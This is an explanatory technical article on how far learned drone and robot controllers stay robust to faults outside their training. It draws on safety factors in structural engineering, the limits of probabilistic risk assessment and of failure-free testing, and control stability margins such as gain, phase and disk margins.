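# Robustness of learned controllers to faults and events outside their training

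## Learned controllers, training ranges and the events left out

A learned controller is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns a machine's sensor readings into commands for its motors. Designers train it instead of writing it by hand. Researchers have trained such controllers to race drones and to walk four-legged robots. The designers choose the range of conditions that training covers, and a machine in use will sooner or later leave that range. For example, a motor may weaken more than it did in any training run, two faults may occur together, or a part may fail in a way that nobody listed. Robustness is the ability to stay safe and useful when this happens. Engineers in older fields build structures to carry more than the greatest load they expect, and designers can likewise require a learned controller to survive more than the worst case in its training. It is still partly unknown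 how far training can meet that requirement, and for which events.

### Feedback, policies and simulated practice

Feedback loops control moving machines. Many times a second, sensors measure the machine's state, the controller computes a command and the motors carry it out. This repetition corrects errors that nobody predicted. If a gust pushes a drone off its path, the next measurement shows the offset and the next command reduces it. The loop works only while the machine responds to commands roughly as the controller's design assumes, and a fault changes that response.

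Machine-learning researchers call a controller a policy, and *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) uses the two words interchangeably. *MAVEN* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained to fly a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, through a series of waypoints as fast as possible. The drone weighs 330 g and can produce a total thrust of 3.5 times its weight. A hundred times a second, the policy takes in the drone's velocity, its attitude (how it is tilted and turned) and the relative positions of the next two waypoints, and outputs a total throttle and three turning rates. A conventional autopilot converts these into four motor speeds.

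The policy was trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. After each step the simulator computes a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to raise the expected sum of rewards, known as the return. Here the reward consisted of progress towards the next waypoint, a small deduction for jerky commands and a penalty for leaving the permitted space, which also ended the flight. Handling safety through a penalty is the weakest of the three levels of safety described by Brunke and colleagues, because training encourages the policy to respect a limit but provides no guarantee or stated probability that it will. All the training took place in simulation. Training for rotor faults took 7.37 billion steps of a hundredth of a second each, equivalent to a little over two years of flight, and finished in 53 minutes on one workstation.

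Each fault in that training reduced the maximum thrust of one rotor. Zhou and colleagues give the range of losses as 0 to 50%, and they simulated losses of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% on each of the four rotors. A policy's training distribution is the set of conditions in its training and how often each occurs. The training worst case is the most severe of those conditions, here a 50% loss.

The usual way to widen a training distribution is domain randomisation, in which designers draw the physical parameters of many simulated worlds at random from chosen ranges and train one policy across all of them. Because the return is averaged over the draws, a rare severe condition has little effect on the policy unless the designers make it frequent. A policy that cannot identify which world it is in must also behave tolerably in all of them, which reduces performance. Zhou and colleagues measured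 this loss with varying mass. On a course with one sharp turn, a policy randomised over 250 to 500 g took 2.63 seconds with a 260 g drone, against 1.54 seconds for a specialist trained on that mass alone. The randomised policy used high throttle for 47% of the flight and the specialist for 71%. With a 440 g drone the gap nearly closed (1.85 against 1.78 seconds), which fits the explanation that the policy flew every drone as cautiously as a heavy one requires.

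Their own design avoids most of this by adapting online, which means changing its behaviour during operation. A second network compresses the recent flight history into six numbers that represent the current dynamics, and the policy takes these as an extra input. The weights of both networks stay fixed. With this adaptation, the 260 g drone needed 1.56 seconds.

### Three ways to fall outside training

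The simplest case is a known variable that goes beyond its training range, such as a 60% thrust loss when the quadrotor was trained only on losses up to 50%. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this extrapolation from interpolation, such as a 45% loss that falls between two trained levels. Extrapolation is at least a well-posed problem, because the simulator already contains the variable. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) uses this fact. Its method approximates the dynamics and rewards as linear functions of the parameters around one training condition, then uses the approximation to generate artificial data for neighbouring conditions. The method requires dynamics that change smoothly with the parameters, and it works only near the training condition.

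An event can also be an unseen combination of known variables. Zhou and colleagues trained one policy for changes of mass and another for thrust loss, so neither was trained on a heavy drone with a weak rotor. In their equations of motion, the torques on a quadrotor cancel only when all four rotors push equally, so in steady flight without spin, no rotor can push harder than the weakest one can. If one rotor has lost a fraction δ of its maximum thrust, the 330 g drone can produce a balanced thrust of at most 3.5 × (1 − δ) times its weight. Hovering takes a thrust equal to its weight, so the drone can hover with a loss of up to about 71%. At 500 g, the heaviest mass in training, that limit drops to about 57%. A 500 g drone with a 50% loss is inside both training ranges, but can produce less than 1.2 times the thrust it needs to hover.

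Nor can designers simply simulate every combination. Ten variables at five levels each already give almost ten million.

The hardest case is a kind of event absent from training, such as a sensor stamping its images with the wrong time, as happened to the Ingenuity helicopter on Mars. The quadrotor's simulator supplies the current velocity and position at every step, and neither of its training ranges involves timing. At 7 metres per second, a position that is a tenth of a second old is wrong by 70 cm. The adaptive part of the policy may make things worse. It learned to link odd flight histories to weak rotors, so it would presumably treat the timing error as a loss of thrust and correct for a fault that does not exist.

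Whether an event is new in kind depends as much on the simulator as on the event. Once a designer adds a random sensor delay to the simulator, image delay becomes a variable with a known range, and a delay beyond that range is a case of extrapolation rather than a new kind of event.

### Known and unknown unknowns

In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2017) draws this distinction between known unknowns and unknown unknowns. Known unknowns are uncertain aspects of the world that a system's models represent, so the system can compute with the uncertainty. Unknown unknowns are aspects that the models leave out. Thrust loss is a known unknown for the quadrotor, and the mistimed image is an unknown unknown. A 60% loss fits neither category well, because the simulator can represent it but the training never included it. It seems best to treat both this loss and the unseen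 combination as known unknowns that the training failed to cover.

Dietterich lists methods for known unknowns that plan against an adversary limited in how much it can disturb the system, or that give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Classical control theory also addresses known unknowns. Brunke and colleagues describe robust control as guaranteeing stability against disturbances within bounds fixed in advance (the uncertainty set). Adaptive control requires engineers to know the mathematical form of the uncertainty, though not its values.

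Dietterich argues that a model cannot include everything, because nobody can list all the preconditions or consequences of an action. To start, a car needs fuel, a charged battery and working parts, but it also needs a tail pipe with no potato in it. A complete model would be undesirable anyway, because error grows with a model's complexity relative to the data available to fit it. Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020) add practical reasons in *Expecting the Unexpected*. People will invent new objects after the system ships, owners will use it in places its developers never saw, developers skip unlikely events to save time and money, and attackers look for cases that nobody prepared for.

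Dietterich's team ran into unknown unknowns when it trained an image classifier on 54 groups of stream insects. The classifier assigned every image to one of those groups, even if it showed a leaf or an unfamiliar worm. After the researchers added a rule for rejecting low-confidence images, the classifier still accepted more than 20% of the novel objects and rejected the same share of the familiar ones. The quadrotor's encoder likewise has to interpret a late clock in terms of the conditions it was trained on.

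His remedies include detecting when a model has failed, modelling cause and effect, keeping several different methods for one task, and enlarging the model. Marron and colleagues argue that designers can prepare for events they cannot identify in advance by using redundant parts, extra capacity and broad rules, such as slowing down when the situation makes no sense.

An *unexpected unexpected* is an event whose kind, not just its size or timing, was unforeseen. A weak rotor does not qualify, because everyone expects rotors to weaken, even without knowing when or by how much. An *unmodelled fault* is a fault of a kind that is in neither the simulator nor the designers' list of hazards.

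### Robust against what, and by which standard

The statement that a drone is robust is incomplete on its own. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, define robustness as a relation with four parts: a target that should stay stable, a modifier that changes, a domain of changes under consideration, and a tolerance. A target T is robust to a modifier M if d(T, Tₘ) ≤ α for every value m in the domain, where Tₘ is the target when the modifier is set to m, d measures the difference, and α is the tolerance. For the quadrotor, T might be the share of courses it completes, M the thrust loss on one rotor, the domain 0 to 60%, and α five percentage points. A policy that fails this test can pass if the domain stops at 45% or the tolerance is raised to thirty points.

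Setting the tolerance involves a further choice, because a machine can react acceptably to a fault in more than one way. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) found confusion in how the common terms were used and proposed definitions. A system is *fail-operational* if it keeps its function at full nominal performance, and *fail-degraded* if it keeps the function at reduced performance, like a car engine in limp-home mode. It is *fail-safe* if it gives up the function and moves to a defined safe condition. All three require the risk to stay reasonable. A quadrotor that finishes the course on time after a fault would be fail-operational, one that finishes late would be fail-degraded, and one that lands at once would be fail-safe. Failing safe is harder for a drone than for a car, because a drone must still fly in order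 to land.

Stolte and colleagues apply these labels to a system only with respect to a specific combination of faults. A single combination that the system cannot handle invalidates a claim about the whole system, so justifying such a claim would require knowing every combination. An unmodelled fault is by definition missing from the list of known combinations.

### Measuring safety surplus

Safety surplus is the ability to stay safe under conditions worse than the training worst case. To measure it along a known variable, the tester holds everything else fixed, raises the severity past the training worst case until the machine no longer meets the chosen standard, and subtracts the training worst case from the severity reached. The formula above gives the greatest balanced thrust in the table.

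| Thrust loss on one rotor | Greatest balanced thrust, in multiples of the 330 g drone's weight | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.5 | Intact drone |
| 50% | 1.75 | Training worst case |
| 60% | 1.4 | Test beyond training |
| 71% | 1.0 | Limit of level hover without spinning |
| 100% | 0 | Dead rotor |

In simulation, the adaptive policy of Zhou and colleagues completed over 70% of random courses at a 60% loss. If the standard is completing 70% of courses, its surplus is at least ten percentage points, and a 95% standard would give a smaller surplus. For their real flights, Zhou and colleagues fitted smaller propellers and reported the loss at hovering thrust, which was about 70% in the worst case. That figure is not on the same scale as those in the table.

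There is no scale for measuring robustness to a kind of event nobody anticipated, because nobody has identified the variable to measure. A policy that tolerates thrust loss by a wide margin may also cope better with a faulty clock, but that needs separate evidence.

### Surplus in the hardware and in the policy

Some of the surplus is in the hardware, as spare thrust, power or strength. Stolte and colleagues give the example of a steering system with two motors. If either motor can supply the full nominal torque alone, the car is fail-operational after losing one; otherwise it is at best fail-degraded. The rest of the surplus is in the policy, which has to produce safe motion with whatever capacity remains.

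A quadrotor with one dead rotor cannot hover level without spinning, whatever its policy. It can hover while spinning if the rotor opposite the dead one idles and the remaining two each carry half the weight, well within their maximum of 0.875 times the weight each. Those two turn in the same direction, so their drag spins the whole drone. A policy that kept trying to hold a fixed heading would crash the same drone. *Upset Recovery Control for Quadrotors Subjected to a Complete Rotor Failure* (2020) describes the most common strategy as giving up control of yaw, the direction in which the drone points, while keeping control of position and altitude. *A Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach To Maneuver A Quadrotor* (2021) reports a learned controller that recovers from such a failure and can still manoeuvre, provided a separate system detects the fault, but it does not regain control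 of yaw.

No policy can make up for lost control authority, and spare thrust is not a reliable measure of how much remains. *Controllability Analysis and Degraded Control for a Class of Hexacopters* (Du, Quan and Cai, 2013) showed that a standard six-rotor drone becomes uncontrollable when one rotor fails, even though it has more rotors than it strictly needs. A controller that ignores yaw can still control the drone, but only if each rotor's maximum lift exceeds a certain value. *Controllability Analysis for Multirotor Helicopter Rotor Degradation and Failure* (Du, Quan and colleagues, 2014) turned the analysis into an index, defined as the largest change in thrust or torque that the rotors can produce in every direction, starting from hover. The drone is fully controllable only if the index is above zero. In the paper's example, the five rotors still working after a failure can together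 lift about twice the drone's weight, but the index is exactly zero. The classical test of controllability misses this because it ignores that a rotor can push in only one direction.

Swapping the spin directions of two neighbouring rotors lets the drone stay controllable after losing any one of four of its six rotors, but not after losing either of the other two. The swap also lowers the intact drone's index from 1.49 to 1.13.

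A policy can also use up the hardware's spare capacity in ordinary operation. The specialist policy that Zhou and colleagues trained for the 330 g drone flew the sharp-turn course with its throttle above 80% for 77% of the time, which left less thrust in reserve in case a rotor weakened. Dietterich points out that in optimisation generally, the best solution often lies on the boundary of what the model permits, which is also where the model is most likely to be wrong.

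## Why engineers build beyond the worst load they foresee

A beam that only just meets the strength its designer calculated is the cheapest one allowed, but it fails if the calculation is slightly wrong. Structural engineers have therefore long required more strength than they calculate is necessary. They usually measure this surplus by the safety factor, the ratio of the load a structure can bear to the greatest load its designers expect. A bridge with a factor of 2 can carry twice that expected load. This practice is the main precedent for asking that a learned controller have a safety surplus, so it matters what the factor protects against and why engineers still use it now that they can calculate much more.

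### Factors and margins

Builders have presumably always added some extra strength for safety, but explicit numbers are more recent. According to Hansson's *Safe Design* (2006), the earliest use of the term "factor of safety" recorded in the Oxford English Dictionary is in W. J. M. Rankine's *A Manual of Applied Mechanics* (1858). In the 1860s, the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts in tension.

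The safety factor for aircraft came from practice more than theory. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, report a nominal factor of 2 in the early 1920s. The US Air Corps wrote 1.5 into its requirements in 1930, at first only for tail loads, and made it a formal design requirement in 1934. Nobody derived the number; aeroplanes whose designs implied a factor of 1.5 were already flying safely, and a single value let the Air Corps hold every type to the same standard.

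US law now distinguishes two loads. eCFR's *§ 29.301 Loads*, a rule for large helicopters in the online Code of Federal Regulations, defines the limit load as the greatest load expected in service and the ultimate load as the limit load multiplied by the safety factor. For large aeroplanes, the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) sets the factor at 1.5 unless another rule specifies otherwise, and eCFR's *Airworthiness Standards* (2026) shows that the section was still in the code in July 2026. Ground equipment such as pressure vessels and lifts has larger factors. The boiler and pressure vessel code of the American engineering society ASME limits the stress in ordinary vessels to the metal's tensile strength divided by 3.5. The European lift standard EN 81-20 requires a lift's ropes to have a factor of at least 12 if there are three or more, and at least 16 if there are two.

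Aircraft have low safety factors because making a structure stronger adds weight. From data on aluminium aeroplanes built between 1930 and 1950, Zipay and colleagues estimate that structural weight grows as the safety factor raised to the power 0.604. Lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.25 would therefore save about 10.5% of the structure's weight, and lowering it to 1.4 would save 4%. NASA accepts 1.4 for spacecraft and makes up for the lost strength in other ways, such as updating the ascent software on the day of launch to keep loads down.

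A safety factor multiplies the expected value, whereas a safety margin is added to it. Air traffic controllers use a margin when they keep aircraft a minimum distance apart. The difference matters most when the expected value is small, because a factor of 1.5 then adds very little, while a fixed margin adds the same protection whatever the value.

Many structural engineers now split the safety factor into one for load and one for resistance, as *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) describes. They take a deliberately high estimate of the load S, such as the value that 95% of loads stay below, and a deliberately low estimate of the resistance R, such as the value that 95% of components exceed. The design passes if γ_S × S ≤ R / γ_R, where both factors are at least 1. With γ_S = 1.5 and γ_R = 1.2, a load of 100 kilonewtons requires a resistance of at least 180 kilonewtons.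 Engineers can raise the factors if they trust their model less, or if more people will be in or near the structure.

### What the extra strength covers

According to standard accounts of structural mechanics that Hansson cites, safety factors compensate for five sources of failure: loads higher than engineers foresaw, materials worse than they foresaw, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, failure mechanisms that may be unknown, and human error, for example in the design.

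Engineers can measure how loads and materials vary, but data are scarce in the tails of the distributions, so probabilities alone may not be enough to account for this variation. In a simple model by Zipay and colleagues, loads follow a normal distribution and every airframe breaks exactly at its ultimate load. If the limit load is three standard deviations above the mean, a factor of 1.5 puts the ultimate load at 4.5. The table compares the normal distribution with the logistic, another bell-shaped curve, when both have a mean of zero and the same standard deviation.

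| Load, in standard deviations | Chance of exceeding it, normal | Chance of exceeding it, logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 14.0% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| 3 (limit load) | 0.13% | 0.43% |
| 4.5 (ultimate load) | 3.4 in a million | 285 in a million |

A few dozen measurements would seldom show which curve is right, yet the two curves give chances of breaking that differ by a factor of more than 80. This problem is known as distribution arbitrariness. Hansson's own example is the strength of materials, where engineers often cannot tell from the data whether a gamma or a lognormal distribution is right. He considers this problem a major reason engineers use safety factors even against hazards they would rather treat statistically.

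More data would not solve the problem for imperfect theory, unknown mechanisms and human error. A calculation does not include the chance that it rests on a mistake, and Hansson finds it hard to see how anyone could adjust it to allow accurately for that chance.

Wortman and Kee (2022) conclude in *Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety* that risk assessments always underestimate risk, because they add up only the known ways of failing. Any probability engineers calculate for the failure of a protective system is conditional on Fₜ, which is everything they know at time t. If nobody has discovered a certain way of failing, its appearance is not an event in Fₜ, and its conditional probability is undefined.

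In December 1995, an electrical fault shut down one of the reactors at the South Texas nuclear power station. All 57 control rods should have dropped fully into the core, but three stopped about six steps (less than three inches) short of the bottom. The rods had passed their routine test after refuelling, but that test times the fall only until the rods begin to brake. Investigators traced the problem to buckling in used fuel assemblies, which engineers had not known to be a danger in that type of reactor. The rods had enough spare capacity to keep the reactor shut down anyway, although nobody had sized that capacity with buckled fuel in mind.

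This argument can be overstated, because engineers can count how often surprises have occurred in a mature kind of machine. The US nuclear regulator, for example, keeps a database of such events. These counts give a rough overall rate of surprises, but that rate is much less useful for a new design, and engineers cannot use it to decide which part to strengthen.

Zipay and colleagues would also remove several items from the list. In their view, the aircraft factor covers loads above the limit, the bending they cause, and parts thinner than analysts assumed but still within tolerance. It does not cover errors in analysis, poor design, variation in materials or manufacturing mistakes, and they consider it luck if spare strength saves a badly made part. *Factor of Uncertainty for Unmanned Air Vehicles (UAV)*, a bulletin on US military practice, instead describes the same factor of 1.5 as compensation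 for problems in design, manufacture and maintenance.

Much of this disagreement is about what engineers may count on the safety factor to cover. If they rely on it to absorb careless analysis, they have used it up before the first flight and have none left for a storm. But the extra metal works the same way whatever caused the overload, so it will absorb some mistakes whether or not anyone meant it to.

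### Probabilities in place of factors

The main alternative to the safety factor is probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts list the ways a system can fail, estimate the probability and consequences of each, and change the design until the total risk is acceptable.

Supporters of probabilistic design regard safety factors as crude. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that because load and resistance both vary, the safety factor is a statistical distribution, and no single value of it has any engineering significance. The paper holds that the probability of failure does have significance and should replace the factor. Suppose two footbridges have the same safety factor, each able to bear exactly 1.5 times its average yearly peak load, and the peaks follow a normal distribution. If the standard deviation is 10% of the average for the first bridge, its chance of collapse in a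 given year is about 3 in ten million. If it is 25% for the second, the chance is more than 2 in a hundred.

Safety factors can also be wasteful. Zipay and colleagues report that NASA budgeted $50,000 for each pound it removed from the Space Shuttle's design, and they blame excessive caution for some of that weight. In a US Air Force report from the 1970s, Muller and Schmid noted that engineers tended to challenge the factor to make airframes more efficient. Muller and Schmid still expected that some factor would continue to be needed, because it covers many contingencies.

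In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) argue that the two methods are complementary. Probabilistic assessment is good for setting priorities and judging how much a safety measure helps. In most applications, though, the uncertainties are too great for it to give an objective probability of failure, and safety factors are indispensable against dangers that can't be assigned a meaningful probability.

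In an earlier paper, Hansson imagines a shipbuilder who presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. A risk assessment shows that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save. Hansson believes a good engineer should include them anyway, because the assessment may be wrong. But the same reasoning would support a second set of lifeboats, and then a third, so it justifies some surplus without determining how much. Clausen and Cantwell answer that a safety factor is a practical rule for making a design safe enough, and that engineers have chosen its size partly because it has worked.

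In practice engineers combine the two approaches. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, holds that a probabilistic method should in principle be able to handle all the uncertainties, but notes that designers still add separate provisions for robustness and quality assurance. *Probabilistic safety goals for nuclear power plants*, from the Swedish radiation safety authority (SSM), describes numerical risk targets as valuable for interpreting assessments, but says strict use of them is usually avoided because the models are so uncertain. NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* sets minimum factors but permits lower ones if an adequate risk assessment justifies them.

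A rule from the FAA (2024), the US aviation regulator, makes the safety factor depend on the probability of a failure. It covers aeroplanes whose systems affect the loads on the structure, such as controls that reduce the effect of gusts. At the moment such a system fails, the structure must withstand the resulting loads multiplied by the factor. The factor is 1.5 if the probability of the failure is 10⁻⁵ or more, and falls linearly with the logarithm of the probability to 1.25 at 10⁻⁹. A failure with a probability of 10⁻⁷ would need a factor of 1.375. The FAA first proposed 1.5 at every probability, but adopted the sliding scale to match the European rule.

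Under the same rule, manufacturers can leave some failure conditions out of the structural analysis if they are extremely improbable, which the FAA defines as an average probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. But the FAA will not accept a probability analysis as proof that a single failure is that rare, because it does not consider such estimates reliable.

### The limits of failure-free testing

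If calculation cannot establish such a rate, engineers can instead run the machine and count failures. Suppose each trial fails independently with probability p. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest p compatible with such a record is the value that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

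Testers would need three billion hours without a failure to show that a controller fails at most once in a billion hours. Running day and night, one machine would take about 340,000 years to log those hours, and ten thousand machines would take about 34 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) used a target ten times as strict, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. They calculated that testers should expect to wait ten billion hours for the first failure of a system that exactly meets this target, or 114 years with ten thousand copies on test. They added that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

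They also considered whether testers could extrapolate from how software improves as programmers correct it. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that only relatively modest claims of reliability are scientifically justified.

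Butler and Finelli saw little hope in accelerated testing for flight control, because they expected each test to take at least as long as real operation. But Zhou and colleagues' drone simulator ran more than 20,000 times faster than real time, even while training the policy. At that speed, one workstation could simulate three billion hours of flight in about 15 years, and 180 workstations could do it in a month. Testers could therefore establish a rate of one failure in a billion hours, but only for the simulated world. If the simulator doesn't include a sensor that mistimes its images, three billion hours of flight with weak rotors won't show how the controller handles that fault.

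The rule of three has the same weakness outside simulation, because it assumes that future operation will resemble the trials. Trials over a mild summer do not bound the failure rate in winter. A software change also raises doubt about all the earlier hours, since the new version is strictly a different system. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, points out that after any change, some of the evidence may no longer be relevant. Checking a claim on the assumption that nothing changes is still useful, because a claim that fails even then must be too optimistic.

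In a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more often than human drivers. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the benchmark was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and the answer was 275 million miles without a death. The rule of three gives the same figure. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles.

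Waymo's driverless taxis have since covered 271 million miles (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*). That is nearly the distance required if there are no deaths, but a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo also updated the software over the years it took to drive those miles, so they do not all belong to one system.

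Testing works much better for common events. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study covering about 50 million miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Over that distance, those rates would mean about 60 crashes for Waymo and about 200 for human drivers, which is enough to compare the two.

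*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* also objects that Kalra and Paddock treat a car as if nothing were known about it except its mileage. Developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence they already had. If the earlier evidence is good, less testing is needed. However, confidence then depends again on design arguments, which can be wrong because of unknown mechanisms or human error.

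### From beams to policies

Much of this reasoning applies to a learned controller. Its simulator is an imperfect theory of the machine, an unmodelled fault is an unknown mechanism, and a programmer can make a mistake in the reward. Optimisation adds another concern, because training rewards a policy for performance under the conditions it meets and does not preserve slack that this performance does not need.

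Carlson and Doyle (1999) studied this effect under the name *highly optimized tolerance*. One of their models is a forest on a grid. Sparks land in some places more often than in others, and each spark burns every tree connected to the one it hits. An optimised layout fills most of the grid with trees and leaves thin firebreaks, close together where sparks are common and far apart where they are rare. This layout yields much more timber than random planting, but if the sparks start landing somewhere new, one spark can burn a very large area. Carlson and Doyle describe such systems as robust to the uncertainties they were designed for but hypersensitive to design flaws and unanticipated disturbances.

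Suppose a designer divides a fixed amount of protection among several hazards. Hazard i has probability pᵢ and receives protection rᵢ, and the damage it does is proportional to 1/rᵢ. The expected damage is then proportional to the sum of pᵢ/rᵢ, which is smallest when each hazard's share of the protection is proportional to the square root of pᵢ. Two hazards with probabilities of 99% and 1% would receive about 91% and 9% of the protection, and a hazard to which the designer assigns a probability of zero would receive none.

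A fault that is absent from training contributes nothing to the expected return, just as if its probability were zero. The quadrotor's reward in the work of Zhou and colleagues had no term for unused thrust, so a policy that flew more slowly to keep thrust in reserve would have scored worse. A policy can still keep some reserve by accident, as their mass-randomised policy did by flying cautiously, but online adaptation removed most of that caution and presumably much of the reserve. Designers who want a reserve can reward it or train on harder conditions than they expect in service, though either may reduce performance.

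However, the analogy has a serious weakness, because a policy has no single quantity like a beam's strength. Strength protects a beam against many causes of overload, so the engineer does not need to foresee the cause. If a floor can carry twice its expected load, it makes little difference whether the excess comes from a crowd, stored books or a mistake in the estimate of the floor's own weight. A policy needs different responses to a weak rotor and a late sensor reading, so learning to handle one may not help with the other.

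Numerical factors are also hard to carry over. If designers applied the aircraft factor of 1.5 to the 50% thrust loss that was the worst case in the quadrotor's training, they would require it to survive a 75% loss, which is too much for it to hover level without spinning. A factor would add no margin for sensor delay, because training included no delay and any multiple of zero is zero. An additive margin, such as ten percentage points of thrust or 50 milliseconds of delay, avoids both problems, but designers can add one only for a variable they have thought of.

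Safety factors also work only if a smaller load or dose is never more dangerous than a larger one. Clausen and Cantwell make this assumption explicit for toxicology, where regulators divide a dose that proved harmless in animals, often by 10 for the difference between species and by another 10 for sensitive people. The assumption is usually reasonable for a static load on a beam, but nothing guarantees it for a neural network. A network could handle a 60% loss of thrust and fail at 45%, so testers have to check the milder conditions too. Learned controllers also lack a service record like the one that gave engineers confidence in a safety factor of 1.5.

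In a flying machine, the closest equivalent to a structure's strength is probably thrust that the policy leaves unused. This spare thrust helps whether the problem is a weak rotor, a heavy load or a downward gust, although the six-rotor drones of Du and colleagues show that it does not always preserve control. The argument from structures applies fairly well to spare thrust, but it gives much weaker grounds for expecting a policy trained against one kind of fault to survive another.

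Even in structures, a safety factor has limited scope. Hansson notes that engineers typically choose each one for a particular failure mechanism, such as one for permanent deformation and another for fatigue. In 1991 a thrust reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767, and the aircraft broke up, killing all 223 people on board. The FAA describes the correction as added redundancy, so that an in-flight deployment would require three failures instead of two.

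On the first flight of the Space Shuttle, the pressure wave from the booster rockets' ignition had a higher frequency than engineers expected. It matched a natural bending frequency of the orbiter, and inspectors later found a buckled strut. Zipay and colleagues report that NASA replaced the strut and used water to suppress the wave on later missions.

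## Stability margins, and how an optimised controller can lack them

Control engineers use stability margins much as structural engineers use safety factors. A stability margin is the amount by which a machine's response to commands can differ from the designer's model before the feedback loop becomes unstable, so that small errors grow instead of dying out. The engineer doesn't need to know the cause of the difference. A worn motor and thin air both weaken the response, and a slow processor and a slow sensor both delay it. However, optimising a controller does not automatically give it a margin. In a classic example, the controller with the best possible performance becomes unstable if its actuator is 0.07% stronger than in the model.

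### Gain margin and phase margin

An oscillation in a feedback loop passes through the controller and the machine, which change its size and shift it in time. Feedback then subtracts the result from the original signal. The loop transfer function L describes these changes at each frequency ω with a complex number L(jω), where j is the square root of −1. Its magnitude gives the amplification and its angle gives the shift. If an oscillation returns at its original size but inverted, then L(jω) = −1, and subtracting it sustains the oscillation instead of damping it. A loop is therefore on the edge of instability when 1 + L(jω) = 0 at some frequency.

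Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, define the margins by multiplying L by a factor f, which equals 1 when the model is exact. The *gain margin* is the range of positive numbers g around 1 for which the loop stays stable with f = g. It allows for an actuator that is weaker or stronger than expected. A drained battery lowers g, and a lighter load raises it because the same force then produces more acceleration. The *phase margin* is the largest angle φ for which the loop stays stable with f = e^(−jφ). It is mainly used to allow for delay.

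One example is L(s) = 25/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10). Substituting s = jω turns the denominator into (10 − 10ω²) + j(10ω − ω³). The imaginary part vanishes at ω = √10, or 3.16 radians per second, where L is 25/(−90). The upper gain margin is therefore 90/25 = 3.6, the factor by which the gain would have to rise to bring L to −1. The gain has no lower limit because the system is stable without control. The magnitude of L is 1 at about 1.78 radians per second, where the angle is short of 180° by the phase margin, 29.1°.

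A delay of τ seconds shifts an oscillation of frequency ω by ωτ radians. The longest delay the loop can tolerate, here about 0.29 seconds, is therefore the phase margin in radians divided by the frequency at which L has magnitude 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) includes this delay margin among its criteria for evaluating controllers. A loop that reacts twice as fast with the same phase margin can tolerate only half the delay.

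Engineers typically require a gain margin of ±6 decibels (dB) and a phase margin of 45°. A gain of g is 20 log₁₀ g decibels, so 6 dB is a factor of 2, and the loop must stay stable if the actuator is twice or half as strong as modelled. The loop above meets the gain requirement but not the phase requirement. A fault that halved the thrust of a quadrotor's rotor at every command would use up the whole 6 dB in that channel.

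Seiler and colleagues warn that these figures are enough only if the model is fairly accurate at the frequencies where the loop is closest to instability. The measurements they show from many hard disk drives match a simple model at low frequencies but differ from it in both gain and phase at higher ones. A faster controller operates at higher frequencies, where the model is less accurate, so it needs larger margins.

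### The disk margin and simultaneous changes

The classical gain and phase margins each assume that nothing else changes. A failing motor often responds both weakly and late, and a small combination of the two changes can make a loop unstable even when it has large margins against each alone. Seiler and colleagues give an example with a phase margin of 45° and a stable gain range of 0.2 to 2.1, which meets the usual requirements even though L passes close to −1.

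A computer searching a large class of controllers can improve both classical margins, gain and phase, while making the loop more vulnerable to simultaneous changes in the two. This was seldom a problem when engineers designed simple controllers by hand with graphs, because those controllers had too few adjustable parameters. Neural networks are a very large class of controllers, so the risk applies directly to them.

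The *disk margin* covers both changes at once. In its symmetric form, f can be any value of (2 + δ)/(2 − δ), where δ is a complex number of magnitude less than α. These values fill a disk around 1 in the complex plane. The disk margin is the largest α for which the loop is stable for every f in the disk. It equals 1 divided by the greatest magnitude of S(jω) − ½ over all frequencies, where S = 1/(1 + L).

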